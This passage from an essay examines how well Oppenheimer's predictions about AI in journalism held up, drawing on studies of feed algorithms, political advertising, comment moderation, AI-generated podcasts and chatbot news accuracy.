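The most relevant example comes from the sociologist Chris Snijders. He used 5,200 computer purchases by Dutch companies to build a mathematical model that predicted whether a purchase would stay within budget, arrive on time and satisfy the buyer. When he applied the model to purchases in other industries, it predicted the results much better than those industries' purchasing managers. Oppenheimer also mentions a study which found that American judges who had graduated from a well-known state university gave much harsher rulings the morning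 after its football team unexpectedly lost.

Neither example is much like a newspaper column. Snijders had thousands of similar purchases, each with a result he could score. A columnist writing about whether a president will survive a corruption scandal has only a few roughly comparable cases, and may spend much of the column arguing about which ones are comparable. The football study shows that judges are inconsistent. That is a serious fault in a court, because similar defendants deserve similar treatment, but readers don't go to different columnists for the same opinion.

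If programs become better than any columnist at predicting politics, a reader could learn from one that the president has a 70% chance of finishing the term. The reader still would not know from that number what the president's opponents want or whether the president ought to resign. A pundit who offered only predictions would risk being replaced, but one who explains events or argues for a position would lose only part of the job and could use the forecast in a column.

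This was a better defence in 2018 than it is now, because language models can also write explanations and opinions, whether or not they are good at forecasting. The main threat to columnists may therefore be cheap, competent prose. Well-known writers have some protection, since their readers want to know what that person thinks. Russell and colleagues' audit found AI text mostly in opinion pieces by occasional contributors and very rarely in those by veteran columnists. This finding is about who uses the tools and doesn't show whether newspapers will need fewer columnists.

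Oppenheimer had doubts about how far to trust algorithms. He quotes a *Politico* article on whether a robot could be president, which points out that it would not take bribes or give in to lobbyists. He replies that people program computers, and that a mistake in what they feed in could lead to very dangerous decisions.

### Searching millions of documents

Oppenheimer's example for investigative reporters is the Panama Papers. In late 2014 an anonymous source began giving the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* internal files from the law firm Mossack Fonseca, and the leak eventually reached almost 13 million documents. The newspaper asked the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists for help, and by Oppenheimer's count nearly 600 journalists from about 100 news organisations took part. Matthew Caruana Galizia built a database that let them search the files for names.

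The database used no AI, but the investigation would have been impossible without it, so it did not put a team of readers out of work. At a minute per document, 600 reporters doing nothing else could have read everything in about nine weeks. But a name in one reporter's documents would have meant little if the matching contract was in another's.

Caruana Galizia expected AI to find connections between names, sparing journalists days of aimless searching. He said it would make reporters more efficient without replacing them. A December 2023 *New York Times* investigation supports him, although it used pictures instead of documents. The newspaper programmed an AI tool to look for bomb craters in satellite images of southern Gaza. Reporters then checked the results by hand, looking for craters about 40 feet or more across, which munitions experts said usually came from 2,000-pound bombs. They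 identified 208 such craters using satellite images and drone footage.

This resembled the Associated Press's hypothetical search for forests destroyed by oil drilling, and people again checked what the program found. The tool made it practical to search a large area, but the reporters still had to decide what to look for, consult experts and establish what a crater of a given size meant. The software again took over a task that few newsrooms could have afforded to pay people to do.

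### What journalists say

Oppenheimer relied on executives' accounts of how journalists felt about automation. Niño Romero and Borges (2025), in *Inteligencia artificial y algoritmos en el periodismo*, surveyed 126 working journalists in Spain and Latin America during the first half of 2024. They found that 88% thought they needed more training in algorithms and advanced technology. Only 17.5% said they knew how social media platforms use algorithms to distribute news, while 51.6% said they partly knew and 31% said they did not.

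The survey also asked which skills journalists needed to understand algorithms. Detecting bias came first (49.2%), followed by data analysis (46.8%) and using verification tools (45.2%). Only 11.1% chose basic programming. Oppenheimer predicted that journalism would stop being a refuge for people who were bad at mathematics. Gilbert had told him that it would be foolish to train a reporter without some data analysis, but fewer than half of the journalists surveyed chose that skill.

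The researchers recruited people who were convenient to reach, so the percentages may not hold for Spanish-speaking journalists in general. They also conclude that automated tools still complement journalists' work instead of replacing it, but they give no survey figures on job losses.

An Argentine survey report, *Informe Encuesta ChatGPT en el periodismo* (2024), found that journalists were using ChatGPT more and did not see it as an immediate threat to their profession. Most thought they needed specific training, and newsrooms had almost no clear policies on its use. These answers are better evidence of how journalists work and what help they want than of whether their jobs are safe, partly because a survey of working journalists leaves out anyone who has already had to change occupation.

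## News selected and tailored by algorithm

Most of the journalists in that survey did not fully understand how platforms choose which news to show people. Oppenheimer expected this kind of selection to become more personal, but his chapter treats three different practices as one:

- **Ranking.** A platform such as Facebook decides which existing articles each user sees, and in what order. Everyone who opens an article gets the same text.
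- **Rewriting.** A publisher changes the article itself to suit one reader.
- **Political targeting.** A campaign or a foreign government uses personal data to choose whom to send a message to, hoping to change opinions or votes.

Facebook can rank an article so low that few users see it, without changing the text. A newspaper can shorten an article for an expert reader with no political aim, so evidence that ranking articles is harmful would not show that rewriting them is harmful too.

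### Facebook puts friends before news

On 11 January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's News Feed would favour friends, family and groups over "public content like posts from businesses, brands, and media", Nieman Lab reported. Space in the feed was limited, so more family posts meant less news. Axios (2018) reported that Facebook also stopped measuring success by time spent on the platform and began measuring it by "engagement", such as comments.

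Oppenheimer writes that the blow came overnight, when many outlets depended on Facebook for almost 40% of their readers. But Facebook had announced a boost for posts from friends and family in 2015 and repeated the principle in 2016, as Nieman Lab pointed out at the time. His 40% figure resembles one from the analytics company Parse.ly, which put Facebook's share of traffic at 43% in 2015. Parse.ly's technology chief told Fortune (2015) that this covered only the sources his company could measure, so Facebook's share of all readers may have been smaller.

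He also thought that Facebook had been helping newspapers balance their books. It brought them readers, but publishers got a mean of only 3% of their revenue from it, according to an industry survey cited in Digiday's *Facebook gives, but continues to take more from publishers*.

Publishers lost the most Facebook traffic years after the announcement. According to Press Gazette, Facebook sent a group of publishers 985 million visits in January 2019 and 1.5 billion in March 2020, as the pandemic began. Visits were still at 1.4 billion in August 2021, then fell for three years to 369 million in December 2024, while Facebook again favoured users' posts over publishers' pages. Press Gazette also found that Facebook's share of referrals to a different set of 792 news sites dropped from 30% in 2018 to 7% in 2024.

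Oppenheimer quoted a warning from *The New York Times* that BuzzFeed would suffer and that the *Times* itself might lose traffic. Both eventually lost traffic from Facebook, which in August 2023 sent BuzzFeed 72% fewer visits than a year earlier and the *Times* 66% fewer, according to Digiday's *Publishers reckon with declining Facebook referral traffic*.

In 2025 Facebook changed its algorithm again to make publishers more prominent, and its use for news started growing, Press Gazette reports. That July its owner, Meta, said it would charge per message for business broadcasts on WhatsApp, which many newsrooms used to send out their stories. WhatsApp is the default messaging service in Latin America, according to an article from Stanford's JSK Fellowships, so the decision affected many of the publishers Oppenheimer's Spanish-speaking readers rely on. He was right that a publisher could lose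 its audience through another company's decision, though the damage had barely begun at the moment he picked.

### The comments at The New York Times

Algorithms can serve purposes other than attracting attention. At the *Times*, an algorithm called Moderator screens reader comments by imitating the newspaper's own moderators. It learned from 16 million comments that they had judged by hand over ten years, according to Digiday's *How The New York Times moderates 12,000 comments a day*. Jigsaw, a sister company of Google, helped develop it.

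Moderator compares a new comment with comments that moderators flagged in the past and gives it a percentage score. The higher the score, the more likely an editor would have found the comment inappropriate. The system publishes some comments automatically and sends the ones it flags to a person. Digital Trends reported that it approved only about 20% of comments at first.

Kinsey Wilson said that 80% of articles were open to comments, but that figure seems to have been a target. In June 2017 the *Times* opened comments on about 25% of articles and hoped to reach 80% by the end of the year, according to CNN (2017). Almost a year later, Adams (2018) wrote in *New York Times*, a post on Google's blog, that the newspaper had tripled the number of articles with comments. Tripling from 10% gives roughly 30%. Adams managed the product at Jigsaw and would have had good reason to mention 80% if the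 *Times* had reached it.

Tripling the space for readers was still an achievement, but the Google tool behind it will close on 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

### Articles that know what you know

Jeremy Gilbert of *The Washington Post* had a more ambitious idea, which was to tailor each article to what the subscriber had already read. Someone reading about Vladimir Putin for the first time would learn that he had run Russia's secret police, but the newspaper would leave out this background for a subscriber who had read hundreds of articles about him in the past year. A reader who had followed the war in Syria would get the day's news without another explanation of who was fighting whom. Gilbert said in 2017 that this was one or two years away.

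Heliograf already chose between prepared paragraphs on election night, so tailoring an article would have needed only one more rule, such as "include the background if this subscriber has opened fewer than five articles on Syria". Judging what the subscriber knows is harder. Gilbert said the *Post* would track only what people read on its own site. Someone who had learned about Syria from the BBC would look like a beginner, and someone who had opened fifty articles and finished none would look like an expert.

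The *Post* does not seem to have met the deadline. Its 2020 podcasts varied election results by the listener's location, but location doesn't show what a listener already understands. The newspaper came closer in December 2025 with "Your Personal Podcast", which Chappell (2025), in *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI*, compared to an audio news feed. In *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes*, a report for the news site Semafor, Tani (2025) wrote that users of the *Post*'s app could choose the topics, length and artificial hosts, and that the newspaper promised they would soon be able to ask questions.

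Semafor reported that some errors were only mispronunciations, but in others the podcast invented or misattributed quotations, or presented a source's opinion as the newspaper's own. Tani (2025) reported in *'Iterate through'* that more than two-thirds of the scripts tested before the launch had failed a check on whether they met the *Post*'s standards, yet the newspaper launched the product anyway. That figure doesn't show how many published episodes contained errors, or how serious those errors were. It is still a terrible result for a newspaper to accept, and Gilbert's original method would have avoided the invented quotations, because a journalist would have written both versions of the paragraph.

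### Bracken's warning

John Bracken of the Knight Foundation was worried about where all this personalisation would lead. Oppenheimer agreed with him. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Platforms want to hold people's attention for as long as possible. Defending democracy is not their job.
2. Agreement holds attention. Opposing views might annoy people and make them leave, so the algorithm feeds them more of what they already like.
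3. People therefore lose what Bracken called a "common public culture" and end up in separate channels.
4. People in separate channels are easier to manipulate and more prone to fanaticism.

Researchers have since tested much of this by changing real people's feeds. The largest experiments took place around the 2020 US election, with Meta's cooperation. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users for *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023). For three months, some users saw the newest posts first, while the others kept the usual algorithm. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms, which is good evidence for the first premise.

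The second is only half right. On Facebook, the chronological feed contained more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences, so the usual algorithm did lean towards agreement. But anger also holds attention. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of feed for about 800 Twitter users. The algorithm showed them more posts attacking their political opponents. Users said these posts made them feel worse about the other side, and they did not prefer the political posts it picked. Bracken's explanation was that people want sweets and the platforms supply them, but here the platform supplied posts that people clicked on and didn't much like.

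Two experiments cast doubt on the third and fourth premises. Guess and colleagues found that the chronological feed had no significant effect on polarisation or political knowledge. In a companion experiment, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) studied about 23,000 Facebook users and cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for some of them. These users saw more from the other side, but none of eight measures of their attitudes changed detectably, including their dislike of opponents and belief in false claims.

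Three months may be too short to undo years of habit, and Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the ordinary feed may have been tamer than usual. Newer experiments on X (formerly Twitter) did find effects. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,256 users during the 2024 campaign and used a browser extension to rearrange their feeds for ten days. Seeing fewer hostile political posts warmed people's feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and seeing more cooled them by about as much. These effects were small, but the experiment was also short.

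Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, assigned almost 5,000 American users to a feed with or without the algorithm for seven weeks in 2023. Switching the algorithm on moved people's views on several issues, including the war in Ukraine, in a conservative direction, but switching it off did not move them back. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after it was switched off. This could explain why the 2020 experiments, which took the algorithm away from people who had used it for years, found so little effect. The algorithm also pushed down posts from traditional news media, but it did not make people dislike the other party more.

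None of these experiments can settle whether a common public culture is disappearing. Such a culture is shared across a whole population, and the experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else's in the country stayed the same.

There is less evidence that political targeting works than Oppenheimer supposed. He cites Cambridge Analytica, a data company linked to Trump's campaign, which obtained private data on about 50 million American Facebook users. That was a serious breach of privacy, but it doesn't show that the data changed anyone's vote. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of more than 60,000 people, some of whom had political advertisements removed from their feeds for six weeks. Removing the advertisements had no detectable effect on turnout,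 polarisation or opinions of the candidates. Most of the presidential advertisements had gone to the parties' own supporters, often to ask for money.

Oppenheimer feared that an unscrupulous group would collect people's data and send each person propaganda tailored to them. On this evidence, the platform's ordinary ranking deserves at least as much suspicion.

### Answers instead of articles

Of the interviewees, Wilson came closest to predicting AI chatbots. He expected voice assistants such as Alexa to keep track of which stories a person had already read or heard, and to continue from there. Oppenheimer had noticed that children would rather ask an assistant a question than type it into Google. But in the chapter, the assistant is a new way to deliver a publisher's story. Neither man describes a machine that writes its own answer from several publishers' stories, so that the reader may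 never open any of them.

That machine also solves Gilbert's Syria problem without needing to know what the reader has read before, because a reader who needs the background can ask for it. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 42% of people who use chatbots for news ask follow-up questions, the most common use, while 34% ask for summaries. The figures come from the institute's annual survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets (full results in Reuters Institute, 2026).

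Chatbots are still a minor source of news. Weekly use rose from 7% to 10% in a year, and only 1% of people call them their main source. Growth has come mostly from outside the richest English-speaking markets, and use for news did not rise in Britain or the United States, according to Press Gazette. Social media and video networks, at 54%, have overtaken television (52%) and publishers' own sites and apps (51%), according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026).

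Publishers worry that people who get an answer from a chatbot won't visit the source. Among people who use chatbots for news, 42% say they always or often click through, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. The true share could be lower, because people may exaggerate how often they check a source. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that 44% of chatbot users trust AI news but "only 4 percent" regularly click through. This comparison makes clicking through look rarer than it is, because the 4% is a share of everyone surveyed, most of whom never use chatbots for news.

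Search is a bigger worry, because far more people use it. Google now puts AI summaries above many of its results. Visits from Google to more than 2,500 news sites fell by 33% between November 2024 and November 2025, and by 38% in the United States, according to figures from the analytics company Chartbeat in The Nation Thailand's *Social media overtakes news websites as AI reshapes global media*. The survey did not attribute the fall to AI alone. The Reuters Institute notes that Google does not show summaries for many searches about breaking news, so they should do most harm to explainers and background articles, the kind of material that Gilbert wanted to show only to readers who needed it.

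*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, found at least one significant problem in 45% of about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed the answers. One in five had major accuracy errors, such as invented details or outdated information, and 31% had serious problems with sources, which were missing, misleading or wrong. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers.

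The journalists ran the test in May and June 2025, and the companies have released much better models since. The problem with sources is the most important one to track because readers may rely on the links to verify the news. In the Reuters Institute's survey, people who clicked through from a chatbot were more likely than search users to be checking whether the news was true, and they can't do that if the link doesn't support the answer.
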